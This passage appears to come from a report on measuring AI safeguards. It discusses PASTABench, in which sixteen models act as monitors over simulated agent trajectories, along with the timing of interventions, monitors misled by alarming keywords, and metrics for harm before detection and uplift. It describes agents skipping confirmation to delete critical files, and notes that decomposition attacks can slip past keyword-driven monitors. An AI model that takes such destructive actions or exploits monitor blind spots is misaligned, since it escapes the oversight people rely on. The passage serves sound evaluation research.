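An attack success rate does not show whether a monitor reacted in time. *PASTABench* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,139 simulated trajectories for measuring this. In each one, an agent works carelessly on a task, such as a laboratory procedure or a digital task, and its actions gradually become dangerous. Each trajectory has two marks, one at the first visible sign of risk and one at the point where continuing would cause irreversible harm. In one example, the first mark is at a notice that some files carry a critical-asset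 tag, and the second is at the agent's command to skip confirmation and delete them all.

If the marks fall on turns 4 and 9, an interruption on turn 2 is early, one on turns 4 to 8 is well timed, and one on turn 9 or later is too late. GPT-4o placed the marks, Gemini 2.5 Pro checked them independently, and human reviewers agreed with 90.4% of the results.

Sixteen models then acted as monitors, reading each trajectory one turn at a time. The best, GPT-4o, stopped the agent at a good moment and named the right kind of risk in 40.7% of trajectories. It stopped the agent too early in 31.1% and too late in 0.7%. On average, the models did both correctly in 28.2% of trajectories and stopped the agent too early in 46.6%. GPT-4o may have had an advantage because it had placed the marks, although Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had checked them, scored only 23.8%. The models are old, and current ones may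 have better timing.

Late interruptions were rare for every model, but this may not mean that the monitors usually intervened in time. Sun and colleagues calculate the on-time rate by subtracting early and late interruptions from 100%, so it may include trajectories in which the monitor never intervened. Early interruptions show that a monitor is too cautious, but because every trajectory leads to danger, the benchmark cannot measure how often it would interrupt entirely harmless work.

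Some monitors seemed to react to alarming words instead of the situation. When Sun and colleagues replaced words such as "knife" and "transfer" with neutral ones, 115 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's early interruptions became well timed, compared with only 27 for QwQ-32B, an open-weight model that had interrupted early about as often. They conclude that the closed models follow a developing risk better, but the result also suggests that the original words had triggered Gemini's 115 early interruptions. A monitor that depends on such words would be poorly suited to decomposition attacks, whose parts contain few of them.

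### Matching the measure to the claim

Detecting an attack early does not always limit the harm. Suppose the newspaper's monitor blocks two crossword readers after 12 questions each. The first asked about short words in a corner of the grid. The second asked about the 12 longest answers, whose letters make most of the rest easy to guess, so this reader has nearly finished the puzzle even though the time to detection was the same.

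To measure the harm done before detection, a tester has to give credit for partial results, which DecompBench's checkpoints make possible. The weak model without refusals completed none of the tasks but passed 5.9% of the checkpoints, so the baseline for harm is slightly above zero.

| Measure | Claim it can support | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Success within a budget | The safeguard held on a stated share of tasks, against these attacks and this many attempts | Whether the attacker needed the guarded model |
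| Uplift over a baseline | The guarded model added this much to what this attacker could already do | Attackers with other skills or other models |
| Time to detection | The monitor reacted within a stated number of steps, at a stated false positive rate | What the attacker had obtained by then |
| Harm before detection | The monitor limited what an attacker obtained before the first alert | What the attacker could add from new accounts or other providers |

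The first two measures are better at showing that a safeguard is inadequate than at showing that it is safe, because a successful attack proves that a weakness exists, while a failed one shows only that the method used did not find one. A claim of low uplift depends especially on how well the testers attacked, because a poor attack makes any model appear to add little.

Developers also need to remeasure uplift when new open-weight models appear, because a stronger baseline can reduce the uplift to almost nothing, as it did in the biology test with Qwen3-235B and GPT-5. A developer who reported only the drop in uplift could make readers think the danger had passed, even if attackers succeeded as often as before.
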